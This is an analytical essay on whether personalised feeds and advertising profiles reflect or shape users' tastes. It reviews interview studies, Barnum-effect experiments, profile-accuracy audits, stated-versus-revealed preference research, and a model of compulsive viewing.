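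People who try to correct their feeds don't always succeed. *We're not all construction workers*, a 2024 study of Latinx TikTok users, drew on 19 interviews and 59 survey responses. The participants used TikTok's features to build feeds that affirmed their identity, but violence and stereotypes kept interrupting them. Participants in the Chinese interviews also had mixed impressions. One searched for exam centres and got posts about good-luck rituals, which she didn't believe in and which made her anxious. Interviews can show that people send signals to correct their feeds, but not how much any signal changes a feed.

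### The comparison with word of mouth

Supporters of this view can also accept that recommendations sometimes lead people to new tastes, but argue that this is nothing special because friends do the same. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) ask whether recommendations are merely the online equivalent of word of mouth, but leave the question open.

Nobody is free from outside influence, so autonomy, or self-government, can't require that. According to one family of theories, people act autonomously when they act on motives they endorse, wherever those motives came from. According to another, they do so when they respond to good reasons, and a suggestion can supply a reason. If a friend tells Ruth about kettlebells and she takes to them, she has lost no autonomy under either theory. It's hard to see why the same suggestion should become a threat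 just because software made it. People are also often wrong about their own preferences, so a recommender's inferences may occasionally be more accurate.

But a recommender differs from Ruth's friend in two ways. The platform may profit from Ruth's attention, while her friend earns nothing from it. The recommender can also keep suggesting kettlebells for as long as she responds, whereas her friend will probably mention them once or twice and then talk about something else. Bonicalzi and colleagues worry about both. They think a recommender becomes a threat when it exploits people's cognitive weaknesses to serve someone else's interests. They also think repetition can make a category more central to people's self-image, so that they come to feel like fans of a genre that hadn't mattered much to them before.

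That last point is close to the rival view. Word of mouth shows that influence is not objectionable in itself, but it isn't evidence that feeds mainly reflect what people are already like. Word of mouth also differs from a feed in that Ruth can ask her friend, "Why kettlebells?"

### Brown on being oneself

The chance to ask why is central to Brown's argument, which draws on both views. The argument is about authenticity, or being true to oneself. Brown thinks authenticity has several parts, and that someone can do well on one and badly on another. Two of these parts matter for recommenders.

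Brown uses "volitional alignment" to mean acting on desires that you endorse. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A first-order desire is wanting something, such as another video. A second-order desire is a desire about your own desires, such as wanting not to want to keep scrolling. In Brown's example, a lawyer chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire, and deep down she would like to be a painter.

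The other part is self-understanding. The lawyer can't follow the desires she endorses until she knows what they are, and she may need help with that. A colleague might start her thinking by asking whether she always saw herself working in law. Brown accepts that such a conversation may partly create the desire to paint. Even so, people who are creating new desires need to know what suits them. A young man set on becoming an oncologist should probably consider how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month, and his mother may be the one to raise the question.

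Brown argues that current recommenders frustrate volitional alignment because they learn mainly from behaviour, which is weak evidence of second-order desires. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point in the 1970s about inferring preferences from choices. You can watch a smoker light a cigarette without knowing whether they are enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another pack. Ruth's twelve seconds on the kettlebell video are ambiguous in the same way.

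Brown also cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set hard-to-override limits on their own screen time. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78 per cent set them and kept them into the final weeks. Overall, screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. Evidently many people don't endorse all the time they spend on their phones.

So the claim that recommendations show people what they already like is ambiguous. "What they already like" could mean whatever holds Ruth's attention, or what she is glad to be interested in. A few of the students whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had noticed the difference. TikTok showed them videos about things like snack foods, which they considered an unhealthy interest. They thought the system had inferred the interest correctly, but this made them uncomfortable and they wished it weren't true.

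Brown goes too far, though, in concluding that current recommenders "cannot track" second-order preferences. One of the people Li and colleagues interviewed deliberately spent longer on snowboarding content, a new interest, than on badminton, an old one, because he wanted his feed to move in that direction. His second-order desire affected his behaviour, and the system could record the result. But it would also have recorded plenty of absent-minded viewing, with no way to tell the two apart. Behaviour therefore provides some evidence, though weak, of what people want to want.

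The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to "listening to algorithms" about our own minds, because it means we stop making up our minds ourselves. Doyle's example is Amazon's Halo wristband, which guesses how wearers feel from their tone of voice. There would be something wrong with announcing that you are angry because of your wristband's guess. Recommenders can do better at helping people understand themselves, and Brown's real-life example is Ellie House.

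Brown replies that the recommendations led House to ask "Could I be bisexual?", but she had to answer the question herself, so she didn't defer to anything. Brown adds that it can be sensible to learn about yourself from people who resemble you. For example, someone deciding whether to have a child might reasonably ask how people with similar lives and personalities have found parenthood.

However, a recommendation can only raise a useful question if the person has some idea why they are seeing it. Brown imagines Farah, a Muslim woman from a conservative family who now considers herself progressive. Her feed contains many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, so she concludes that she must still behave like one and cuts down contact with her conservative relatives to change. But if the app chose those posts mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim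 population, she has distanced herself from her family to get rid of a trait she never had.

This is why Brown wants recommenders to be explainable. If Farah reads that "users like you" engaged with these posts, she still needs to know whether "like you" refers to her behaviour or her neighbourhood, and how much each counted. Advice from people is also more useful when it includes a reason the listener can judge, as in "You should take the job, because you'd be a great manager."

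Engineers can either add explanations afterwards to a model that nobody fully understands, or build the recommender from parts that people can interpret. Bonicalzi and colleagues warn that user-friendly explanations may be "ultimately fake narratives" that don't match what the system did. Brown admits that we still lack the technical means to explain the most sophisticated recommenders.

Brown's other condition is that people should be able to control recommenders, which would mainly help with volitional alignment. A platform could survey people about what they want from their feeds, offer a recommender they can talk to, or let them plug in a ranking service run by someone else, such as a group of universities. Many people ignore the controls they have now, but Brown points out that this doesn't mean they would ignore better ones.

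The two conditions can conflict. If House had chosen everything in her feeds herself, she would probably never have found the "sapphic" playlist. Brown proposes a control that also reveals the inference, such as a message saying that she often engages with posts popular with the LGBTQ+ community and asking whether she would like more of them. This would at least give her a statement to agree or disagree with, but other people might also see the guess about her sexuality on her screen.

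Brown's argument only partly supports the reflection view. House could discover that she was bisexual only if she already was. But if people also create some of their desires, as Brown allows, then some apparent discoveries will be desires that the feed helped to create, and these may feel the same as real discoveries.

### What the interviews leave open

That is a general problem with asking people whether a feed fits them, because they will say yes on either view. Ruth will sincerely recognise herself in the videos whether she always had a taste for kettlebells or got it from watching them. One student told Lee and colleagues that her feed "just becomes more and more specific the more I use it", and thought its accuracy was "pretty insane". TikTok may have been getting better at predicting her tastes, but her tastes may also have been moving towards what it showed her, and she would have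 had no easy way to notice. Lee and colleagues don't claim to have separated the two. They asked how people perceive the algorithm, and they describe a cycle in which users shape the feed and it shapes how they understand themselves.

This problem doesn't arise for the student who struggled with Spanish, but her feed reflected a fact about her life, not a taste. Another participant liked videos about parenting. She may have been a parent long before she used TikTok and still have come to like those videos there.

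To find out whether the taste or the recommendation came first, researchers would have to record people's tastes before they started using an app, or vary the recommendations at random. The MovieLens experiment randomized its recommendations and found that they raised viewing, so existing taste can't be the whole explanation. Taste may still be a large part of the explanation, because the system had picked every film in the experiment as one the user would probably like.

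The other weakness is that Lee and colleagues recruited only active TikTok users, and people are more likely to stay active if the feed suits them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people join an app and the feed fits 50 of them. If 45 of those 50 stay, but only 10 of the other 50 do, then 45 of the 55 active users, or 82 per cent, will tell an interviewer that the feed fits, compared with 50 per cent of everyone who joined.

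In the Chinese interviews, 12 of the 34 participants had stopped using a platform or switched to another when the recommendations no longer matched their interests or became repetitive. One took a break after watching a couple of videos about OpenAI had filled his feed with posts about AI, and found fewer of them when he came back. But all 34 were still active users of at least one such platform, so people who had given up on personalised feeds altogether are missing from this sample too. People may also leave for reasons other than poor recommendations. Some of the participants who took breaks were afraid of becoming too dependent on the feed, and a feed that fits very well could make that worse.

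The focus groups in Milan had a somewhat broader membership, since Gandini and colleagues recruited them through a museum's public call and didn't require them to be keen users of any platform. They complained more than the students in California. A kindergarten teacher said that she could never find teaching material for her work, but that if she watched a trashy television show just once, she kept getting recommendations for it. Another participant hardly used Facebook because it kept showing the same things. The comparison is rough, because the Milan groups were discussing news and talked mostly about Facebook and Instagram.

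Some of them also stayed on platforms without feeling that the recommendations reflected them or did them any good. Gandini and colleagues describe a mixture of resignation and enjoyment, in which people saw that the platforms' commercial aims conflicted with what they wanted and accepted this as a condition of using them. One participant had stopped posting opinions and "liked" as little as possible to give the algorithm less information. When the moderator asked whether they were still logged in, they said of course, because "you can't leave completely" now that public debate happens on social media. Someone like that may follow recommendations every day, which counts as acceptance, without recognising themselves in the feed or changing to fit it.

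## Whether people accept inferences because they are accurate

People filter out inaccurate inferences to some degree. Summers and colleagues found that a targeted ad had no effect on people it didn't fit at all. If people accepted only true inferences, accepting them would do little harm. Ruth would watch the kettlebell videos because she likes kettlebells, and would ignore whatever the app got wrong about her. But an inference can be moderately accurate and still be wrong in important ways.

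To judge how well people tell true inferences from false ones, we need to know how often they accept each kind. If someone accepts 90 per cent of true inferences and only 10 per cent of false ones, their agreement is good evidence that an inference is true. If they accept 80 per cent of the false ones, it is very weak evidence. Most of the research below measures agreement without establishing which inferences were true.

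### One description for everyone

People readily accept descriptions that are not specific to them. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about topics such as hobbies, reading, and secret hopes. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, including "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Forer had taken most of them from an astrology book sold at newsstands.

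The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was about 4.26, and 34 of the 39 students gave it a 4 or a 5. They also judged each of the 13 statements separately and accepted 10.2 of them on average.

Thirty-eight students accepted the statement about being self-critical, but only 12 accepted one saying that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. So they were judging the statements rather than accepting them all, and they may have judged most of them correctly, because most people do criticise themselves. Forer called such a statement "universally valid", meaning that it applies about equally well to nearly everyone.

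The participants mistakenly took the sketch as evidence that the questionnaire worked. All but one rated the questionnaire 4 or 5 for how well it revealed personality, although the sketch was not based on their answers. That rating was not significantly related to how many of the sketch's statements they accepted. The harshest critic accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4.

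Accepting true inferences can do harm. If an app told Ruth that she likes music and sometimes puts off exercise, she would be right to agree, but she might wrongly conclude that the app understood her and then believe what it inferred about something more important.

Psychologists call this the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed more than three decades of experiments and found that most people rate such descriptions as good or excellent. Ratings also tend to rise when the experimenter tells people that the description was written for them, rather than that it is true of people in general. Summers and colleagues similarly told some students that an ad was based on their browsing.

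However, a recommender's inferences are often much more specific than Forer's statements. As Dickson and Kelly point out, few people would accept that they have one brown eye and one grey eye. "Interested in kettlebells" falls between that claim and "critical of yourself", since it's fairly specific but Ruth can't check it directly, as she can her eye colour.

### Invented predictions about investing

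In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) tested more specific claims and attributed some of them to AI. (This is not the Lee who interviewed TikTok users.) They recruited 300 people online and analysed data from the 238 who finished and passed the attention checks. Participants gave the date, hour and place of their birth, took a short personality test, and played a ten-round investment game with $10,000 of virtual money. The researchers promised them personalised predictions about their future investing from astrology, personality psychology and AI.

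In fact, the researchers had prepared the predictions in advance. Half the participants, chosen at random, read that they made rational decisions and that their portfolio would do better than average. The other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse. Each person got the same prediction three times, attributed to a different source each time and with a different introduction. In the introduction to the AI version, participants read that the AI turned their "clicks, likes, and digital whispers" into a map of their future choices.

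Participants then rated each prediction from 1 to 7 on four qualities: validity, personalisation, reliability and usefulness. The validity score came from two statements, that the prediction was convincing and that it was accurate. For the AI prediction it was 5.10, well above the midpoint of 4. This figure is a statistical model's estimate for a reference group, women with a bachelor's degree who had read the flattering prediction, rather than the average of all 238 participants.

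People who read the unflattering prediction scored it 1.19 points lower, for an estimated score of 3.91, just below the midpoint. The invented predictions seem to have been convincing mainly when they were flattering, although Lee, Amores and colleagues conclude that people generally found them convincing. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a thesis based on the same 238 people, reports that flattery raised all four ratings.

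People may have believed the prediction because they wanted it to be true. Most people may also already think that they handle money sensibly, in which case they believed the prediction because it matched their view of themselves. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the analysis didn't compare the predictions with how people really invest. Some of those who read that they were rational investors presumably are, so the result shows that people will believe a prediction that isn't based on their data, but not how often they believe false ones.

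The source made some difference. The astrology version scored 0.66 points lower for validity than the AI version, while the personality version scored about the same as the AI one. Since every version gave the same verdict, the gap must come from the label, the introduction or both.

An analytic thinking style does not seem to have made people more sceptical of the AI prediction. The researchers measured it with a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking and with short puzzles, such as what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second (the answer is second). Each extra point on the combined score went with a validity rating 0.13 points higher, which was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent range ran from −0.01 to 0.26, so any tendency for analytic people to find the prediction less valid was probably very small.

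Attitudes mattered more. People rated the AI prediction as more valid if they liked AI, were interested in their own investing behaviour, or believed in paranormal things such as precognition. Older people and more conscientious people were more sceptical. By the model's estimate, the person with the strongest paranormal beliefs would score the prediction about 1.6 points higher than an otherwise similar person with the weakest.

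Lee, Amores and colleagues describe belief in AI predictions as a kind of "rational superstition", partly because people who believed the astrology prediction also tended to believe the AI one. That correlation is weak evidence of superstition, because both predictions made the same claim about the person, and anyone who agreed with one had good reason to agree with the other. Belief in the predictions was also linked to paranormal beliefs, which is harder to explain this way, though participants answered the questions about paranormal beliefs after seeing the predictions, which may have influenced their answers.

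### Explaining away the app's mistakes

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes keep trusting a system after it has wrongly inferred something about them. *How personalisation could be changing your identity online* (Kant, 2016) describes a handful of 18- and 19-year-olds who used Google Now, an app that displayed information it predicted they would need. It gave some of them news about stocks, and they supposed that Google knew their parents owned shares. It also planned a commute to work for people who didn't have one, and they thought this was because they had once lied about their age on YouTube.

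Kant suggests instead that Google had designed the app for a typical user who follows the stock market and commutes. If that's right, the stock and commute information wasn't based on anything Google Now had inferred about these teenagers. They thought of themselves as exceptions instead of wondering whether the app was treating everyone the same.

In a separate study of 36 web users, Kant found that some women who had seen weight-loss ads on Facebook assumed it had profiled them as overweight or keen on fitness. But the advertisers had simply aimed the ads at women aged 24 to 30.

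The Google Now study is very small, and Kant says that it doesn't represent users in general. It also doesn't show people accepting a false inference about themselves, because none of the teenagers came to believe that they had a job. They kept trusting the app by finding a reason for its mistake, much as Forer's harshest critic rejected most of the sketch and still approved of the questionnaire. But someone who can always find such a reason is unlikely to report an error, even if the platform makes reporting easy.

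### What people say about their real profiles

Pew Research Center's *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, published in January 2019, reports the largest survey cited here of how people judge their own profiles. In 2018, Pew directed a representative sample of 963 adult Facebook users in the United States to a page where Facebook listed the interests and traits it had assigned to them for advertising. Seventy-four per cent hadn't known the list existed.

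Fifty-nine per cent of the users said that Facebook's list reflected them accurately (13 per cent "very" and 46 per cent "somewhat"), and 27 per cent said that it didn't. Most of the others had no list to judge. Fifty-one per cent were uncomfortable with Facebook making such a list.

These answers are now eight years old. The survey also asked how accurate the list was as a whole, and a third of the users had 21 or more categories, so a few striking hits could easily outweigh many misses in a user's rating. Forer concluded in 1949 that overall verdicts are more likely to mislead than judgements of separate statements.

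Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2019), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, asked about individual interests and got a much less favourable result. They recruited 220 people in the United States and Pakistan and collected their advertising profiles from Google, Facebook and two data brokers (companies that trade in personal data). Facebook alone listed an average of 524 interests per person. Some were as broad as "Food" or "Music", while others were as specific as steak sauce or the International Federation of Accountants.

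Each participant rated 20 interests picked at random from their own profiles at Google, Facebook and one of the brokers. Participants were strongly interested in only 27 per cent of these. Roughly nine in ten found less than half of their interests relevant if only strong interest counts, and just over half did if a middling answer counts too.

Bashir and colleagues asked participants about the ads they remembered seeing, to check whether people had given low ratings because they didn't know what interested them. Someone may not realise, for example, that they want a new car until they see an ad for one. People generally found an ad useful if they had rated the underlying interest as relevant, and not if they hadn't. This suggests that the low ratings weren't just due to people misjudging their own interests, although they may have forgotten many of the ads that didn't interest them.

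### Comparing profiles with independent answers

In both studies, people saw the inference before they judged it. If people tend to agree with whatever a system tells them about themselves, their agreement can't be used to measure accuracy.

In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) compared the labels that data brokers attached to members of a survey panel with what those members had said about themselves in surveys. They also calculated how often a label would be right if it were assigned to people at random.

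| Label | Correct | Correct if assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Male | 42.3% | about 50% |

The sport label has the highest score, but the fitness label improves more on chance. Sport scores well partly because the category covers anyone who played or followed any sport, went to sports events, or wanted to read about them. "You are interested in sport" is therefore close to one of Forer's statements.

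Overall, the gender label was less accurate than random guessing. It was right for 51.4 per cent of people in households without children but only 37.2 per cent in households with children. Neumann and colleagues suggest that family members sharing a computer confused the brokers.

The random figures for the three interests came from other published sources, which may have defined an interest differently, so the gaps are approximate. Data brokers also see only fragments of what people do online, while a platform can record everything Ruth does on it. Neumann has since told the news site The Record that audiences built from such third-party data are still often inaccurate.

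Google does much better on simple facts. Reitinger, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time*, tracked the advertising profiles of 158 people in the United States for a week in late 2022. When Google assigned a gender or age bracket, it matched what the person had reported 95 per cent of the time for gender and 89 per cent for age. An audit using 2016 data had found accuracy of no more than about 75 per cent for either.

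These scores should also be compared with a baseline. About 61 per cent of the people in the gender comparison were women, so a system that called everyone female would have scored the same percentage. The largest age bracket held only 31 per cent of people, which makes the age result more impressive. But Google asks for a date of birth and gender when someone opens an account, and all the participants were signed in, so some of these "inferences" may just have been things they had told Google.

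A system can also be accurate on average but always wrong about one group. Google misclassified the gender of all four non-binary participants. Four people are too few for a reliable error rate, but a profile that offers only "male" and "female" can't be right about them.

Reitinger and colleagues counted how many people had each interest in their profile, but didn't ask whether the interests were correct. "Shopping" appeared in 97 per cent of profiles, "Books & Literature" in 96 per cent and "Restaurants" in 95 per cent. Almost anyone would accept these, just as Forer's students accepted that they were self-critical. But most of the 3,250 attributes in the study appeared in fewer than one profile in ten, so the profiles also contained a lot that was specific. Someone who rates the whole list can't easily tell whether the common attributes or the specific ones impressed them.

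### Why an accuracy rating needs a comparison

In an invented example, an app shows Ruth and thousands of other users the interests it has inferred about them, and the users rate 85 per cent of those interests as accurate. The company would probably be pleased to publish that figure.

Now suppose that researchers repeat the exercise but mix in interests chosen at random from the app's full list, without telling users which are which. If users call 60 per cent of the random interests accurate, a system that picked interests at random would score 60 per cent, so the app's information about users accounts for only 25 of its 85 points. If users accept only 10 per cent of the random interests, that information accounts for 75 points.

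The choice of comparison matters too. Instead of random interests, the researchers could show Ruth the profile of another woman of her age in her town. If she called 75 per cent of that profile accurate, then most of the app's success with her would come from her age, gender and location, and months of tracking her would have added only 10 percentage points.

Another method is to show people two profiles and ask which one is theirs. Someone guessing will be right half the time. Dickson and Kelly describe experiments in which psychology students tried to tell their real test results from a version with all the scores reversed. Final-year and graduate students could do it reliably. Second-year students did it in one experiment but not in another, perhaps because the group was too small to reveal a weak ability.

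Neither Pew Research Center nor Bashir and colleagues showed people anyone else's profile, so we don't know how many of the users who called their Facebook list accurate would have said the same about a stranger's. The missing comparison could also make a low accuracy score look worse than it is. If people are strongly interested in only 5 per cent of random topics, a profile that is 27 per cent right is much more accurate than a random list.

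### Resistance and distrust

People also sometimes reject how a system categorises them. Facebook had given about half the users in the Pew Research Center survey a political label, and 27 per cent of those users said it described them badly. The share was 36 per cent among self-described moderates, 25 per cent among conservatives and 20 per cent among liberals. Facebook also assigned some users a "multicultural affinity" with African American, Hispanic or Asian American culture, and 37 per cent of them said they had no strong affinity with the group.

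People can object to an inference even when they think it is right. Among users who called Facebook's list of categories for them accurate, 48 per cent were uncomfortable that the list existed, compared with 78 per cent of those who called it inaccurate. Accuracy therefore does seem to make people more comfortable with being categorised.

People can be uncomfortable with an inference and still believe it. Ruth may hate that an app has worked out her age precisely because she knows the app is right. Bashir and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 64 per cent of people found targeted advertising invasive. That is a complaint about privacy, and it doesn't show whether those people believed what the ads implied about them.

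General distrust of algorithms may not protect people much either. In the investment experiment, participants scored the reliability of the AI source 0.91 points lower than the validity of its prediction, and personalisation 0.23 points higher than validity. They felt that the prediction described them even though they doubted its source, so someone who distrusts algorithms in general could still accept what a particular one infers about them.

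The older experiments give little sign that people either defer to computers or reject them. Dickson and Kelly describe two in which students received their personality descriptions either as a computer printout or in handwriting. The format made no significant difference to how accurate the students thought the descriptions were. These experiments took place decades before personalised feeds existed, so attitudes may well have changed.

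The best evidence that people aren't simply gullible comes from asking them how specific a description is to them, as well as how accurate it is. In an experiment by Harris and Greene, which Dickson and Kelly summarise, students received vague descriptions, their real test results, or a reversed version of those results. They rated the vague descriptions as the most accurate but also as the least specific to them. They could evidently tell that a description was true of them and of nearly everyone else. It is less clear that people draw this distinction unprompted, and an app that asks Ruth only whether an interest is accurate doesn't prompt her to draw it.

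Even a careful answer may not test the original inference, because reading the inference may already have changed how people describe themselves. In a 1974 experiment that Dickson and Kelly also describe, people read an astrological profile that called them either high or low in dominance, then filled in a personality questionnaire. Those told they were dominant rated themselves as more dominant than the others did. Comparing the profiles with those answers would have made the profiles seem surprisingly accurate.

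## What would show that an inference about someone's tastes is wrong

To contest an inference, Ruth needs a way to show that it is wrong. If an app records her age as 52 when she is 34, her birth certificate proves the app wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give a similar example from banking. An automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because the bank's outdated figures show her debts as too high for her income. Aisha can work out the correct debt-to-income ratio herself.

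The only evidence of whether Ruth likes kettlebell videos is what she says and what she does, and the two can conflict. She might say she has no interest in kettlebells, even though the app's records show that she watched sixty kettlebell videos to the end.

The evidence that would show an inference is wrong depends partly on what the app has inferred. "Ruth will probably finish this video" is a prediction about behaviour, so we can test it by checking whether she finishes the video, whatever she thinks of kettlebells. "Ruth likes kettlebell videos" is a claim about her tastes, and could be false even if she finishes every one. People easily mistake the first kind of inference for the second, as Ruth does when she decides she must be a gym person.

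### Her behaviour or her word

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, inferred from what people choose, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want. The usual argument for relying on behaviour is that people don't always admit to their tastes, even to themselves. They may also give whatever answer makes a good impression, a tendency survey researchers call social desirability bias. Ruth, for example, may well say she wants documentaries and then watch celebrity gossip.

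Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared what 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 said they wanted in a feed with how they reacted to posts. Participants had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but their reactions a few minutes earlier had shown no such preference. The coins may show what participants really wanted, or only what they thought they ought to want. We also can't tell from this study how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately left out people who didn't have one.

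One argument for taking people's word is that they know what their behaviour meant. A participant in the same study "liked" a conspiracy-theory post and then got many similar posts they didn't want. The participant knew the "like" wasn't a request for more, but the platform could only infer what it meant.

People who say what they like are sometimes making a decision as well as reporting a fact. If Ruth says "I'm done with gossip" and reads some the next day, she has a second-order desire not to want gossip, and one lapse doesn't show that she lacks it.

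Companies that have both behavioural data and survey answers sometimes treat the answers as the standard. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes questionnaire answers as sparse but better than behavioural data, because they directly reflect "the user's true satisfaction". Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks people how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. When Meta's older rules classed a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time. A new model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2 per cent.

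Meta also reports how often each method was right overall and what share of the real matches it found. These figures imply that users said yes to about 39 per cent of the videos, so the old rules were only about nine percentage points better than picking videos at random. By users' own account, a very large platform was often wrong about what interested them. But Meta learned this by surveying a sample of users, and Ruth cannot use the survey to dispute a particular inference about her.

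People's descriptions of what they want can also lead to a bad feed. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds based on interviews with their users. These feeds drew strong reactions, both for and against, more often than feeds that people had specified in a more structured way. Perhaps those who disliked the result had described their wishes badly, or the feed didn't match what they had said.

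### A model of inconsistent preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that behaviour can mislead a platform even if its only aim is to make users happy. In the paper's example, a guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the same conclusion might have been correct.

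In their model, each user has an impulsive side, called system 1, and a reflective side, called system 2. After each item, the impulsive side may carry the user straight on to the next. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The outcome depends on four numbers:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time.
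- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

If the user opens the app at all, the expected number of items in a session is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected net value of the session to the reflective side is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

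The first term in each formula covers the items the reflective side wants. The second covers the items the user goes on to watch because they can't stop. Each item in the second term subtracts *W* and adds no value for the reflective side.

The table compares two invented feeds for Ruth, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| | Feed she can easily leave | Moreish feed |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| p | 0 | 0.75 |
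| Videos she wants | 8 | 5 |
| Videos she can't stop watching | 0 | 3 |
| Session length (T) | 8 | 8 |
| Net value to her (S) | 8 | 2 |

The app records eight videos in both cases, although the first feed is worth four times as much to her. If the company makes the second feed even more moreish, Ruth's sessions get longer, reaching ten videos when *p* is about 0.83. At that point, the five videos she regrets cancel out the five she wanted. If *p* rises any further, she stops using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues think something like this may happen when heavy users of a platform suddenly delete their accounts.

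The model also implies that Ruth coming back to the app tomorrow would be better evidence of what she values than her staying for another video today, because the reflective side decides whether to open the app.

However, the model assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones, which isn't always obvious. Ruth might regret every comedy clip she watches only because she grew up believing that comedy was a waste of time. The model shows how behaviour can mislead a platform, but it doesn't show that people's considered statements about themselves are correct.

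### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter's engagement ranking chose for users with what those users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each one, the top ten tweets chosen by the ranking and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users saw both sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

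Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political tweets it chose lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. Someone who looked only at time spent would therefore think the ranking suited people better than their own ratings indicate, and would miss their lower ratings of political tweets. Anger may be part of the reason, since the political tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and readers felt angrier after reading them, by 0.37.

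These differences in preference are small, and they are averages, so they don't show which inferences about which users were wrong. The overall result suggests that engagement is some guide to what people say they want. But a chronological feed is a weak baseline, since it doesn't use predictions of which tweets a person would like.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed by keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was happier and less angry than the algorithm's. It also contained less political hostility, but almost entirely because users had turned down attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. People answering mainly to make a good impression would presumably have turned down both kinds, so the answers seem fairly candid. However, the engagement ranking had picked about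 half of the tweets they rated, and there may have been few civil ones from the other side to choose from.

Research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found a different pattern for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group, while ranking by what they said they wanted showed them fewer. Perhaps people click on posts from their own group out of habit and would rather not. Or perhaps they do prefer their own group and don't like to say so, whereas they feel no shame about disliking the other political party. We can't tell from the clicks and answers alone which explanation is right.

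### The viewing history and the "actual self"

People sometimes trust a record of their behaviour over their own account of themselves. In *Algorithmic Mirror*, Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues (2025) built a tool that turns someone's YouTube history into an interactive map. Fourteen people used it, each with a history of 20,000 to 40,000 videos. A language model sorted the videos into topics and summarised each person's interests, to imitate what a platform might infer. Nine of the 14 found the results accurate, although these were not YouTube's own inferences.

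One participant said he had been unaware of "the gap between my perception and my actual self". He treated the viewing data as his real self and his own view of himself as mistaken. Another was surprised by how much time she had spent on things she "didn't really want to watch". She compared it to constantly eating junk food without a mirror to show her the effects. She saw the data as evidence of a bad habit that went against her real preferences.

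Both reactions make sense. People forget much of what they watch, and one participant rediscovered a long run of videos about nail polish. So if someone believes they mostly watch lectures, their watch history can show that they don't, but it can't show whether they enjoyed what they watched instead.

The label can also be wrong even when the history is accurate. One participant found that the tool had inferred an interest in "weight loss" from his fitness videos.

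All the participants had university degrees, and a researcher was there to encourage them to reflect, so their reactions may not be typical. One participant's interests had shifted over the years, and she wondered whether she or the algorithm had changed them, which the map couldn't show.

### An error that nobody finds

It may be impossible to tell afterwards whether an inference about someone's tastes was wrong. In an invented example, Ruth would at first click on 30 per cent of kettlebell videos and 35 per cent of chess videos, but the system underestimates her interest in chess.

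| Click rate | Kettlebells (A) | Chess (B) |
|---|---|---|
| System's first estimate | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| True rate at the start | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| True rate after months of seeing only A | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The system shows her only kettlebell videos, because it estimates that she is more likely to click on them than on chess videos. After a thousand videos she has clicked on about 300, as it predicted. She would have clicked on about 350 of a thousand chess videos, but she never sees one, so the system gets no evidence that its estimate for chess is too low.

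Now suppose that seeing so many kettlebells raises her liking for them to 0.40. When the company finally runs a check by showing her both topics, it finds that its estimate for chess was too low, but kettlebells still score higher, at 0.40 to 0.35. The check seems to confirm the original ranking, even though chess should have ranked first at the start. If the system had begun with chess, her liking for chess might have grown instead, and the same check would have seemed to confirm the opposite ranking.

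An early check would have been better, but it is hard to do for one person. A hundred chess videos would probably show that 0.20 was too low, since Ruth would click on about 35 of them instead of 20. To be fairly sure that she preferred chess to kettlebells, the company would need to show her about 700 videos on each topic, which would make the gap of 0.05 twice its standard error. By then, the kettlebell videos might have changed what she liked.

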